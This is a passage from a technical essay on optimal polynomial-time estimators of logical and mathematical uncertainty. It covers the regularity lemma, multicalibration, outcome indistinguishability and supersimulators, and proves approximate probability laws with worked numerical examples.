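|E[(h(x) − f(x)) · T(x)]| ≤ ε

for every test T in the class, and we can build h from O(1/ε²) of the tests using a few simple operations. (O(1/ε²) means at most a constant times 1/ε².) Later papers call this the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, after a theorem of Endre Szemerédi that approximates any large graph by a simple one.

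One of the two proofs constructs h by correcting mistakes. Start with h = 1/2 for every question. If some test T has E[(f − h)T] > ε, the estimate is too low where T is large, so add εT to it. The Brier score falls by

E[(f − h)²] − E[(f − h − εT)²] = 2ε·E[(f − h)T] − ε²E[T²] ≥ 2ε² − ε² = ε².

If the estimate is too high instead, subtracting εT lowers the score by at least ε². The corrections continue until no test detects an error larger than ε. The constant 1/2 has a score of at most 1/4, and no score is below zero, so the procedure makes at most 1/(4ε²) corrections. For ε = 0.1 that is 25, no matter how many questions or tests there are.

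If a correction pushes an estimate outside the range from 0 to 1, we can move it back to the nearer end. Trevisan and colleagues instead let the running total leave the range and clip only the values they output. Their h is therefore a clipped weighted sum of tests, but the same argument works only after they add a term for the overflow to the score. They use the range from −1 to 1 and start at 0, which gives a limit of 1/ε² corrections.

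Here is the procedure for the four questions, with ε = 0.1 and two tests, one that is 1 on the first pair and 0 elsewhere, and one that is 1 on the second pair and 0 elsewhere:

| Corrections so far | Estimate, first pair | Estimate, second pair | E[(f − h)T] for the second-pair test | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.170 |
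| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.145 |

The first-pair test never detects an error, because the errors on questions 1 and 2 cancel. The procedure stops after three corrections, with the second pair at 0.8 and a score of 0.145. The reasoner could have given the second pair 1, which would have brought the score to 0.125. A smaller ε would get closer to these values but could take more corrections.

The other proof treats the problem as a game between someone who picks a simple estimate and someone who picks a test. By the minimax theorem of game theory, either some mixture of simple estimates passes every test, or some mixture of tests detects errors in every simple estimate. If there were such a mixture of tests, we could round its output to a few levels and, for each question, estimate the average answer among the questions at the same level. This estimate is simple, and its errors cancel within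 every level, so the mixture doesn't detect them. Some mixture of simple estimates must therefore pass every test. The average within a level is again a conditional expectation, for a reasoner who sees only the question's level.

If the tests are all the Boolean circuits with at most s gates, h is a circuit of size s multiplied by a polynomial in 1/ε. It is therefore larger than the tests it passes, and larger tests may detect its errors. Trevisan and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, using a function drawn at random from a suitable family of hash functions. The function takes the values −1 and 1, and is likely to have a correlation of at most 0.1 with any function that a circuit of size s computes. But a circuit larger by only a polynomial factor in the length of the question can compute it exactly. Used as a test, that larger circuit has a correlation of 1 with the truth and at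 most 0.1 with any estimate of size s.

The regularity lemma gives one estimate for tests of size n² and another for tests of size n³, and the first may fail the larger tests. This is the main difference from an F♯-optimal estimator, which has to pass tests of every polynomial running time.

### Tests that see the estimate

An estimate can also pass every test in a fixed class and still be poor. In the four-question example, the estimate (0, 1, 1, 1) is wrong about both questions in the first pair. Its errors are −1 and 1, so they cancel, and neither test detects anything. Its Brier score is 0.5, four times the best score and twice that of the constant 1/2. So two very different estimates can both pass when there are few tests. (The regularity lemma promises that a good simple estimate exists, not that every estimate passing the tests is good.)

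The proof of Theorem 2.2 compares h with a competitor q, which requires E[(h − f)(h − q)] to be small. If q is one of the tests, then E[(h − f)q] is at most ε. But h is not one of the tests, so nothing limits E[(h − f)h], which is 1/4 for (0, 1, 1, 1). If we add a test that outputs the estimate itself, and h passes it, then the score of h is at most 4ε above that of every competitor in the class. A polynomial-time adversary can run the estimator to get the estimate, but a test from a fixed class may be too small to do so, in which case it needs the estimate as an input.

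Computer scientists also developed such tests while studying fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) considers algorithms that estimate, for example, the probability that a person will repay a loan. Such a predictor is calibrated on a group if about 70% of the members it gives a 70% chance of repaying do repay, and likewise for every other value. (Optimal estimators have a similar property.) But a lender could assign every member of a poor community that community's low average repayment rate. The predictor would then be calibrated on the community but would still harm the members who are able to repay.

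*Multicalibration* requires a predictor to be calibrated, up to an error α, on every set in a large collection of overlapping sets, such as all those that small circuits can recognise. If a small circuit can use the lender's data to pick out the members who can repay, the predictor can't treat them like the rest. The condition doesn't cover sets that nobody could have recognised in advance. For example, if a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and two stay dry, the forecast was far too high on the set of dry days, but nothing distinguished those days beforehand.

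Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor always exists. If circuits of size s recognise the sets, and each set contains at least a fraction γ of the population, a circuit of size O(s/(α⁴γ)) can compute the predictor. Their algorithm finds it from a sample of people with known outcomes by making repeated corrections, as in the regularity lemma. The algorithm can also start from an existing predictor and correct it without increasing its squared error. But finding the corrections can be hard. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance when some rule in a given class does.

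Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, put the two lines of work together. They ask whether an observer can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes that someone has made up by tossing a coin with the predicted probability for each person. If the outcomes are 0 or 1, this is the betting game again. An observer A who sees a question x and an outcome y, and accepts or rejects the pair, distinguishes the two cases by

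|E[(f(x) − p(x)) · (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))]|,

where p is the predictor, so A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) acts as her stake.

They define four levels, which differ in how much of the predictor the observer may see. Their example is a medical board that checks a program's estimates of five-year survival:

| Level | What the board sees besides patients and outcomes | Size of a predictor that withstands boards of size s |
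|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample access | The estimate for each patient in the sample | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle access | Estimates for up to q patients of its choice | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | The program itself | Not polynomial in s and 1/ε, under plausible assumptions |

The no-access level corresponds to *multiaccuracy*, which requires only that the average estimate on each set be right, and the sample-access level corresponds to multicalibration, though converting between these notions changes the allowed errors. Dwork and Pranay Tankala later noted that every known construction of multicalibration itself requires a predictor larger than s/ε². With oracle access, the size grows much faster because a correction may call the previous version of the predictor q times, and that version may call the one before it. Dwork and colleagues prove that, under the same plausible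 assumptions, the size can't be polynomial at this level either. They conclude that a court or regulator checking such a program should be able to query it, rather than only inspect its past predictions.

The adversary in Definition 2.13 resembles the board with code access. This adversary sees only one estimate, but its program can include P's program and any advice that P uses.

We can also derive a comparison of Brier scores from outcome indistinguishability. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) builds tests from losses. For squared error and a competitor c, the test computes (y − c(x))² − (y − p(x))². If each outcome y is a coin toss that gives 1 with probability p(x), then p(x) is the best possible estimate, so the test is at least zero on average. If the test distinguishes real outcomes from these coin tosses by at most ε, its average on real outcomes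 is at least −ε, so p's Brier score exceeds c's by at most ε. This is the conclusion of Theorem 2.2 with an explicit error, but it holds only for competitors whose tests we have included.

### Consequences for hard problems

*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) points out that multiaccuracy is exactly the condition in the regularity lemma, so multicalibration, which is a stronger condition, gives a stronger lemma. The stronger lemma divides the questions into O(1/ε) pieces, and a fairly small circuit can compute which piece a question belongs to. On each piece that isn't too small, the tests can't distinguish the true answers from tosses of one coin with a fixed bias v.

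This gives a stronger form of Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 hardcore lemma. Suppose that every efficient algorithm gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least a fraction δ of the inputs. Impagliazzo proved that there is then a "hardcore" set of inputs on which somewhat weaker algorithms do hardly better than guessing. The regularity lemma yields a hardcore set that contains a fraction δ of all inputs, but the best possible fraction is 2δ, since guessing on that many inputs, and being wrong on half of them, already produces mistakes on a fraction δ of all inputs.

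Casacuberta and colleagues' version doesn't assume that the function is hard. Each large enough piece contains a hardcore set that makes up at least a fraction 2·min(v, 1 − v) of it, where v is the fraction of yes answers in the piece. If 24% of the answers are yes, the set takes up at least 48% of the piece, enough to match the yes answers with an equal number of no answers that the tests can't separate from them. If the function is easy, v can be 0 or 1 in each piece, and the hardcore sets are then empty. Combining the sets gives the fraction 2δ in Impagliazzo's original setting.

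Work since 2024 has shown that some of these results need less than full multicalibration. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) lists several papers that use *calibrated multiaccuracy*, which requires calibration only over the whole population and correct averages on each set. This condition is easier to achieve than multicalibration and is enough for hardcore sets of the best possible size. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) extends the regularity lemma from one-bit answers to answers whose length is logarithmic in the length of the question. In this extension, the tests also take a low-complexity summary of the question as input, and the simulated answer can follow the distribution of the true answer given that summary.

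### Estimators that withstand larger tests

Dwork and Tankala prove that for every yes-or-no function on strings of n bits, there is some size s and an estimator of at most that size, which they call a *supersimulator*, whose errors no circuit of size s¹⁰⁰ can detect with an advantage above 0.1. The hash-function example doesn't contradict this, because it fixes the estimator's size first and then uses a truth function that is hard for that size. In Dwork and Tankala's result, the size is chosen after the function.

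An estimator can pass every test whose size is at most the 100th power of its own. Suppose a test of size s¹⁰⁰ catches an estimator of size s. Correcting the estimator with that test makes it roughly as large as the test, and we then look for a test that is larger by the same power. Each correction lowers the Brier score by at least 0.01. The score starts at 1/4 or less and cannot fall below 0, so after at most 25 corrections no such test remains. The hash function doesn't prevent this, because the estimator eventually becomes large enough to compute it.

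The bound of Dwork and Tankala allows s to be as large as n to the power 10³⁰⁰, which is polynomial in n but far too large to be practical. They credit the substance of the result to the code-access construction in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, which does not mention it. They have since merged their paper into *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025).

Dwork and Tankala consider an observer who receives k samples, all from one of two distributions, and has to say which one. A circuit of limited size may do much worse than an observer with unlimited computing power. They show that, for a suitable size s′, each distribution has a stand-in that circuits of size s′ can barely distinguish from the original. The best circuit of size s′ then does as well on the original samples as an unlimited observer does on samples from the stand-ins, to within kε. So we can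 replace the limit on the observer's computing power with a real overlap between the stand-ins.

A supersimulator comes closer than the regularity lemma to what Kosoy and Appel ask for, but it passes tests only up to one fixed power of its own size, with one fixed error, and s depends on the function. Dwork and Tankala compare this with a 2024 result that the neural network with the lowest squared error among those of a given size is automatically multicalibrated, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. Both results hold because the score can't keep falling by a fixed amount as the size grows. F_uni similarly allows exceptions at scattered computing budgets.

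## Which laws of probability the estimates obey

Kosoy and Appel justify treating the estimates as probabilities by proving that they obey approximate versions of the usual laws of probability, with a bound on the error in each case. This needs proof because neither definition of an optimal estimator includes those laws. An optimal estimator only has to score well, and an F♯-optimal one only has to prevent every efficient adversary from making a profit.

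### Calibration

Corollary 3.1 shows that optimal estimators are approximately calibrated, as a loan predictor is when about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance do repay. Let α be the share of questions whose estimate lies between A and B. Then for some ε in the fall space, the average true answer to those questions lies between

A − √(ε/α) and B + √(ε/α).

If ε = 0.0001 and 1% of the questions have estimates between 20% and 30%, the slack is √0.01 = 0.1. Those questions then turn out true between 10% and 40% of the time.

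To see where the square root comes from, suppose the estimates in the range are too high by b on average. A competitor could subtract b from each of them and leave the others unchanged. This lowers the average squared error within the range by 2b·b − b² = b², so the whole score falls by αb². The original estimator is optimal, so αb² ≤ ε and b ≤ √(ε/α). The competitor needs the value of b for each K, but a rounded value between b/2 and b is enough, since it gives at least three quarters of the improvement. The advice can include this rounded value.

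The betting game gives a different bound. An adversary who stakes 1 on every question in the range wins αb on average. If the estimator is F♯-optimal with the same ε, then αb ≤ ε, so b is at most ε/α, and this argument needs no advice. For ε = 0.0001 the two bounds are:

| Share of questions in the range | Slack if the estimator is optimal | Slack if it is F♯-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
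| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 |

The direct argument gives a tighter bound than Theorem 2.1 because it takes into account that the competitor changes only 1% of the estimates. Theorem 2.1, which also requires only that the estimator be optimal, limits the adversary's winnings to about √ε = 0.01. For a range with 1% of the questions, that allows a bias of 1, which is no restriction.

Theorem 3.1, the general result, replaces the range with any bounded, non-negative weight W(x) that a permitted algorithm can compute from the question and the estimator's coin tosses. If α is the average weight and δ is the average of the weight times the error, then δ²/α lies in the fall space. So an optimal estimator is also calibrated on, for example, the numbers that end in 9 and have an estimate between 20% and 30%. This is close to the multicalibration of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, but it covers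 every efficiently recognisable set instead of a fixed collection. The guarantee weakens as the set becomes rarer.

Calibration is one form of the principle that an estimator can't predict its own errors. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) takes this as a general principle for algorithms that estimate a mathematical expression from a set of arguments about it. One precise version, called iterated estimation, requires that an estimator with few arguments not expect further arguments to raise or lower its estimate on average. The friend with the licence plate meets this requirement. After she has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as factors, her estimate is 23.7%. The chance that 7, 11 and 13 aren't factors either is 6/7 × 10/11 × 12/13, or 71.9%. If none of them is a factor, her estimate rises to 32.9%, and otherwise it drops to zero, so on average it stays at 23.7%.

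Iterated estimation requires the estimator's expectations about its own outputs to be consistent. The same paper also considers objective conditions, which average the errors over a known distribution. F♯-optimality is one such condition. Setting the stake to 1 shows that the average error is close to zero, and setting it equal to the estimate shows that the error is almost uncorrelated with the estimate.

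### When an adversary reweights the questions

An estimator that is optimal for one distribution of questions may do badly on another. Proposition 2.12 covers the case where an efficient adversary changes the distribution by giving each question x a weight W(x), which must be bounded, non-negative and efficiently computable. Even when these weights multiply the squared errors, no competitor does noticeably better than the optimal estimator P.

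The proof is short when every weight is 0 or 1. For any competitor Q, consider the hybrid that uses Q where the weight is 1 and P everywhere else. This hybrid is a permitted algorithm, so it beats P by at most an error in the fall space. It differs from P only where the weight is 1, so the same bound applies to Q's advantage over P there.

For other weights, Kosoy and Appel build a hybrid for each threshold t, and this hybrid uses Q on the questions with W(x) ≥ t. The hybrids use Q on a question of weight 3 at every threshold up to 3, so integrating their advantages over t counts each question in proportion to its weight.

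The hybrid receives its threshold as advice, rounded to some precision ζ in the fall space, which takes about log 1/ζ bits. A fall space is *ample* if the growth space for advice allows that many bits. Every fall space is ample when the advice may have any polynomial length. For errors of order 1/(k+1), the threshold takes about 20 bits at k = 1,000,000, compared with three for the step size in Theorem 2.1. Kosoy and Appel also assume an ample fall space in Theorem 3.1, because they use Proposition 2.12 to prove it.

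Corollary 2.1 restates the result for a new distribution, in which the probability of a question is proportional to its old probability times its weight. P is still optimal, but we have to divide the permitted error by the average weight. For example, an adversary who asks only about numbers that end in 9 keeps a tenth of the questions, so the permitted error grows tenfold. To ask only questions whose answer is yes, she must be able to recognise them efficiently. In that case, unless these questions are very rare, an optimal estimator for the original questions would already give nearly all of them an estimate close to 1.

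### Sums and implications

Like expected values, F♯-optimal estimates combine linearly. If P₁ and P₂ are F♯-optimal for f₁ and f₂ over the same distribution, then t₁P₁ + t₂P₂ is F♯-optimal for t₁f₁ + t₂f₂, for any rational t₁ and t₂ (Proposition 3.1). The errors combine in the same way, so if an adversary wins at most ε₁ against P₁ and ε₂ against P₂, it wins at most |t₁|ε₁ + |t₂|ε₂ against the combination. If two properties never hold for the same question, the sum of their F♯-optimal estimates is an F♯-optimal estimate that one of them holds. Likewise, if P is an F♯-optimal estimate that the answer is yes, 1 − P is an F♯-optimal estimate that the answer is no.

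Kosoy and Appel call this result trivial, but their proof requires F♯-optimality. If we know only that P₁ and P₂ are optimal, we must first apply Theorem 2.1, which requires a small amount of advice and replaces the errors with their square roots.

The law that leads to logical omniscience, P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, also has an approximate version. Let L be a set of questions contained in a larger set M, such as the primes that end in 9 and all the primes. Whenever the estimate that x belongs to L is higher than the estimate that x belongs to M, an adversary can stake 1 on the first being too high and the second too low. The true answer for L is never above the true answer for M, so her total winnings are at least the average excess, which must therefore be small. Proposition 3.2 implies that we can also lower the estimate for L to the estimate for M wherever it is higher and keep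 it F♯-optimal, so that the inequality holds for every question.

The law applies only when the inclusion holds for the whole family of questions, so it doesn't require logical omniscience. "1 + 1 = 2" implies that 7614829 is composite, but it doesn't imply that every seven-digit number is composite, so the law places no limit on the estimate for the plate. If every number in the family were composite, the reasoner would have to be nearly certain of it, but this would be easy because an algorithm that always answers "composite" would have a score of zero.

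### Conditional estimates

Textbooks usually define the expected value of f given a condition L by a formula:

E[f | L] = E[χ_L·f] / Pr[L],

where χ_L is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The friend on the pavement used this formula when she multiplied 1/15.85 by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 = 15/4. Of all integers, 4/15 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and she divided by that share.

Kosoy and Appel define a conditional estimate as an optimal estimate for the distribution restricted to questions that satisfy L. The reasoner knows that someone has filtered the questions, but she may not be able to check the condition. With this definition, Kosoy and Appel have to prove the formula, which they do in two forms. Let D(L) be the share of questions that satisfy L.

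- Theorem 3.2: if P_L is F♯-optimal for the condition and P_{f|L} is F♯-optimal for f given L, their product is F♯-optimal for χ_L·f. The conditional estimate may have an error as large as ε/D(L), and the product still has an error of order ε.
- Theorem 3.3: if P_L is F♯-optimal for the condition and P_{χf} for χ_L·f, the quotient P_{χf}/P_L is F♯-optimal for f given L, with an error of order ε/D(L). We have to cut off the quotient at some bound on |f|, because P_L may be close to zero or equal to it.

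Both proofs use one identity:

P_L·P_{f|L} − χ_L·f = (P_L − χ_L)·P_{f|L} + χ_L·(P_{f|L} − f).

The first term on the right is the error of P_L times a number that an adversary can compute. She could use that number in her stake, so F♯-optimality keeps the term's contribution small. The last term is zero whenever the condition fails, so the error of the conditional estimate counts only on a share D(L) of the questions. Multiplying by D(L) shrinks the error in the product theorem, and dividing by D(L) enlarges it in the quotient theorem.

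If ε = 0.0001 and the condition holds for half the questions, the bound on the conditional estimate's error is about 0.0002. The bound rises to 0.01 if the condition holds for one question in a hundred, and to 1 if it holds for one in ten thousand, at which point the theorem no longer constrains the estimate. The bound grows because P_L and P_{χf} only have to be good on average over all the questions, so all of their permitted error could fall on the few that satisfy the condition.

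The quotient also gives a number for questions where the condition is false, but that number has a definite meaning only if different optimal estimators agree on it.

### Independent questions

The expected value of a product equals the product of the expected values when the two quantities are independent. It isn't obvious what independence means when both answers are already fixed. Informally, f₁ is independent of f₂ if knowing f₂(x) doesn't help an efficient algorithm estimate f₁(x). Kosoy and Appel don't formalise this in general, but their Theorem 3.4 covers the case where f₁ depends on only part of the question, and anyone given that part can generate the rest of the question together with an answer to f₂.

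A *sampler* is an algorithm that generates questions together with their answers. Kosoy and Appel compare it to an examiner who has no more computing power than the students but can still set problems that they can't solve and know the answers.

Let π be a permitted algorithm that extracts a part y = π(x) from the question. The theorem has three conditions:

- The parts π(x) follow some distribution E, up to an error in the fall space. This error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.
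- There is a function g of the part such that f₁(x) = g(π(x)), apart from an average absolute difference in the fall space.
- Given a part y, the sampler produces a question x′ and a number t. The question x′ follows the distribution of the questions whose part is y, up to a total variation distance whose average over y is in the fall space. For a given y and x′, the average of t equals f₂(x′), again apart from an average absolute difference in the fall space.

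The numbers t must be bounded and correct on average, but any one of them may be far from f₂(x′). The sampler may also use advice, which may be random. If P₁ is F♯-optimal for g and P₂ is F♯-optimal for f₂, then P₁(π(x))·P₂(x) is F♯-optimal for f₁·f₂ with the same fall space.

The error of the product splits in two:

P₁P₂ − f₁f₂ = P₁·(P₂ − f₂) + (P₁ − f₁)·f₂.

An adversary can't profit from the first part, because it is the error of P₂ times a number she can compute. The other part is the error of P₁ times the true answer f₂(x), which she may be unable to compute. But she can run the sampler on π(x) and use x′ and t in place of x and f₂(x). This hardly changes the average, and it makes the product an ordinary bet against P₁, on which she can win at most a small amount.

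The simplest case is a pair of questions drawn independently (Corollary 3.2). We then need one sampler for the first question, which need not produce an answer, and another that produces the second question with an estimate of its answer. If polynomial advice is allowed and the questions have polynomial length, both samplers always exist, because the random advice can contain a question and its answer.

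One example is estimating the probability that two hard-core bits are both 1. Each bit is computed from its own random strings u and v, and the question about it gives only h(u) and v. If the one-to-one function h is hard to invert even with polynomial advice, the best efficient estimate for either bit is 1/2. A sampler for these questions is easy to write, because whoever picks u and v can compute both the question and the hidden bit. The conditions therefore hold, and 1/4 is an optimal estimate that both bits are 1. Its Brier score is 3/16, compared with 1/4 for an estimate of 1/2.

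The other laws then give estimates for more complicated statements about the two bits:

| Statement | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits are 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/4 |
| At least one bit is 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 | 3/4 |
| The bits differ | 1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The first bit is 1, given that at least one is | 1/2 ÷ 3/4 | 2/3 |

These are the same values as for two tosses of a fair coin.

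Multiplication fails if we use the same bit twice. A bit times itself is the same bit, so the estimate should be 1/2, not the 1/4 that multiplying gives. A bit times its opposite is always 0, so the estimate should be 0. The sampling condition rules out both cases. In both, the answer to f₁ depends on the whole question, so the sampler would have to produce an unbiased estimate of the hidden bit from h(u) and v, which a hard-core bit doesn't allow.

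Kosoy and Appel see a resemblance to the XOR lemma of Andrew Yao, which says roughly that if single bits are somewhat hard to predict, it is much harder to predict whether the number of 1s among many independent bits is odd. If p₁, …, pₙ are estimates for n independent bits, the laws above give an estimate p for an odd number of 1s that satisfies

1 − 2p = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)⋯(1 − 2pₙ).

For five bits with estimates of 24% each, the right-hand side is 0.52⁵ ≈ 0.038, so p is about 48%. This argument works for a fixed number of bits, while Yao's lemma also allows the number of bits to grow with the size of the problem.

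### And, or, not

Statements don't have to be independent or mutually exclusive, and an estimator for a family of statements doesn't automatically give a probability to "φ and not ψ". One solution is to include such formulas in the family. We would then like the estimates to be coherent:

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

According to *Optimal predictor schemes*, an optimal predictor for the true sentences of a formal logic approximately satisfies this equation for a suitable distribution over sentences. The argument, also from 2015, is that both sides estimate the same thing. Suppose someone draws pairs (φ, ψ) at random, and P is F♯-optimal for each of the three kinds of formula that these pairs produce. Then P(φ) is an F♯-optimal estimate of whether φ is true, and by linearity so is the sum on the right. Let Δ be the difference between the two sides. An adversary can compute Δ and use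 it, with the appropriate sign, as her stake against each of the three estimates. The true answers cancel, so the average of Δ² is at most the sum of what she wins on the three bets.

The difficulty is the assumption about the distribution. P is optimal for one distribution over formulas, and φ, "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" can't all follow that distribution exactly. If a share s of its formulas were true, the equation would give s = s + s, so almost no formula could be true. But it is enough if none of the three kinds is rare. For example, let an efficient sampler draw φ and ψ independently from a family of simple statements, and let a third of the questions be of each kind. An adversary who bets on only one kind wins at most ε over all the questions, so at most 3ε per question of that kind. The average of Δ² is therefore at most 9ε. (The sampler is necessary because an adversary who sees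 only φ has to make up a ψ before she can compute Δ.)

With ε = 0.0001, the typical difference between the two sides is at most 0.03. Because this bound applies only to an average, the estimates could still be off by 1 on about one pair in 1,100. Logical induction, the method of Garrabrant and colleagues for pricing logical sentences so that no efficient trader can exploit the prices, instead guarantees that the probabilities of fixed sentences become coherent in the limit.

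We get the rule for "not" by letting φ be certainly true, which makes the estimates for ψ and "not ψ" add up to about 1. The rule for "or" follows from those for "and" and "not", since "φ or ψ" means that φ and ψ are not both false.

The construction is simpler for families of questions in which the conjunction of two questions is also in the family. One example is whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. If two formulas x and y have no variables in common, joining them with "and" gives a formula m(x, y) that is satisfiable exactly when both are. We can then use P(m(x, y)) for "x and y", and P(x) − P(m(x, y)) for "x and not y". These estimates are coherent by construction, except when the difference is negative and we have to replace it with zero. Under similar assumptions about the distribution, this correction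 is small on average, for the same reason as in the law about implications.

### Certainty and the logarithmic score

Calibration also limits how often an optimal estimate of exactly 1 can be wrong. If a share α of the questions have an estimate of 1, the answer is yes for at least a fraction 1 − √(ε/α) of them. For ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.25, this fraction is 98%. With the same ε, if only one question in ten thousand has an estimate of 1, all of those answers could be no.

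Kosoy and Appel leave out the logarithmic score, but later work suggests that calibration would hold under it too. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves that a predictor has a small calibration error if smoothly adjusting its output would reduce its loss only slightly. This result holds for a broad class of proper scoring rules that includes the logarithmic score.

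A similar argument gives a version of the betting game. Let g be the log-odds of an estimate p, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). If we subtract a small amount t·S(x) from g, with S between −1 and 1, the average logarithmic loss falls by at least

t·E[(p − f)·S] − t²/8.

So if no efficient adjustment lowers the loss by more than ε, then t·E[(p − f)·S] ≤ ε + t²/8. Choosing t = √(8ε) shows that the adversary wins at most √(ε/2) on average, or about 0.007 for ε = 0.0001. As in Theorem 2.1, the bound is of order √ε. But the argument works only if p is never exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite, so an estimator that might sometimes be wrong would have to avoid those values.

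## When optimal estimators exist

The laws in the last section apply to optimal estimators, but all the examples so far come from hard-core bits and rest on an unproven cryptographic assumption. Kosoy and Appel also prove two general theorems, which guarantee that an optimal estimator exists but do not specify its estimates. Both theorems treat errors as negligible if they lie in F_uni, the fall space that averages errors over computing budgets.

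### The best short program

Theorem 5.1 covers every estimation problem, even one whose answers no program can compute. It takes a problem with questions of size j and adds a budget k, which has no effect on the questions and only limits how long the estimator may compute. Kosoy and Appel motivate the budget with the licence plate, since the probability that 7614829 is prime should depend on how much time there is to try divisors. (They admit that this example would strictly fit only if they replaced polynomial time with NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly.)

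For each j and k, the advice is the program, among all those up to a certain length, with the lowest Brier score on questions of size j when run for k steps. The estimator runs this program on the question for k steps and outputs the result, after moving it into the range of possible answers if necessary. There are finitely many programs of the permitted length, so a best one always exists. If the questions and answers are computable, someone could find the best program in advance by trying them all, though this would take an enormous amount of computation. Otherwise the advice may be uncomputable.

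In the original version of the theorem, in *Optimal predictor schemes*, the advice was the best Boolean circuit of size at most k. A later forum post, *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice*, reduced this to a program of at most log k bits, with logarithms to base 2. An estimator with a larger budget can still hold a competitor's longer program and advice. Suppose the competitor's program has 40 bits and it uses 3 log k bits of advice. Together these take 40 + 3 log k bits, which is the logarithm of 2⁴⁰k³, so the estimator can hold both once its budget reaches 2⁴⁰k³. This is a polynomial in k, although the factor 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion.

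### A competitor with more time

Kosoy and Appel call this construction "rather trivial", and by design no short program does better in k steps. But the definition of an optimal estimator also requires comparing it, at the same k, with competitors that use more steps, such as k² or 2⁴⁰k³. The difficult part is showing that such a competitor does better by at most an error in F_uni.

Suppose that a short program answers every yes-or-no question of some size exactly if it runs for T steps, and that with less time nobody can do better than a constant estimate of 1/2. The estimator then scores 1/4 at every budget below T and 0 from T onwards. A competitor that uses k² steps already scores 0 when k reaches √T, so it wins at every budget between √T and T:

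| Steps needed (T) | Budgets at which the competitor wins | The same budgets measured by log log k |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 2⁸ to 2¹⁶ | 3 to 4 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 2³² to 2⁶⁴ | 5 to 6 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2⁵¹² to 2¹⁰²⁴ | 9 to 10 |

The number of bad budgets grows enormously from row to row, but they always span one unit on the log log scale. F_uni weights errors evenly on this scale, because its weights of 1/(k log k) add up to about 0.48 over each unit of log log k. The competitor's advantage of 1/4 therefore adds about 0.12 to the sum, whatever T is.

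In general the score may fall gradually, or in several drops. Kosoy wrote out the key observation in 2015, that raising a number to a power adds a constant to its log log. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the competitor's computation at budget k takes at most kᶜ steps, and that its program and advice fit within the length allowed at budget kᶜ. At any budget from kᶜ upwards, the competitor is then one of the candidates for the advice, so the estimator scores at least as well as the competitor did at budget k.
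2. Let S(k) be the estimator's score. The competitor's advantage at budget k is at most S(k) − S(kᶜ).
3. Since log log kᶜ = log log k + log c, this is the amount by which the score falls over the next log c units of the log log scale.
4. Add up these falls along the whole scale. Each value of the score counts once as a starting point and once, with a minus sign, as an end point. Everything cancels except a stretch of length log c at either end, so the total is at most log c times the highest score.

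The score can't rise by much, because the estimator must later match its own earlier version, which is another of its competitors. This limit matters because rises could offset large falls in this total.

The power c depends on the size of the question. For example, a competitor that takes j·k steps stays within k^(1 + log j) steps for k ≥ 2, so c is about log j and log c is about log log j. The definition of F_uni therefore allows the sum of the weighted errors to be as large as a constant times log log p(j), for some polynomial p.

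This bound holds for any problem, but it guarantees little at practical computing budgets. Against a competitor that uses the square of the estimator's time, log c is 1, so on yes-or-no questions the falls add up to at most 1/4. The competitor can therefore lead by 0.01 or more over at most 25 units of the log log scale. But all the budgets from 2 to 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, take up only about 8 units, so the competitor could lead by 0.01 at every one of them without contradicting the theorem.

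Dwork and Tankala use the same counting argument to bound the size of a supersimulator, an estimator that passes tests much larger than itself. If each correction raises the size to the power c, it adds log c to the log log of the size. Their search takes at most about 1/ε² such steps, where ε is the error they allow. They need only one good size for each function, whereas an optimal estimator has to do well at almost all budgets, in the sense of F_uni.

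Ignoring larger errors could have made Theorem 5.1 trivial, so it matters that F_uni is strict enough for Kosoy and Appel's other results to be meaningful. With logarithmic advice, F_uni is ample, because it contains the error 1/(k+2), which takes about log k bits to write down. The estimators from Theorem 5.1 are therefore approximately calibrated and remain optimal when an efficient adversary reweights the questions.

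### Questions that come with answers

Theorem 5.2 removes the need for advice for problems that have a sampler, an algorithm that produces questions together with their answers. One example is whether the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit product of two primes leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. We can easily pick two random 300-digit primes, multiply them, and record the product with the answer.

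A sampler's answers only have to be right on average for each question. For example, suppose a function h maps many strings to the same value. The question is a value of h, and the true answer is the fraction of strings with that value that begin with a 1. A sampler can pick a string u at random and output h(u) as the question and the first bit of u as the answer. Each answer is 0 or 1, even if the true answer is 0.3, but the answers to each question average to the true answer. Any efficient program that outputs pairs of a string and a bounded number is a sampler for some estimation problem, because we can treat the string as the question and define its true answer as the average of the numbers paired with it.

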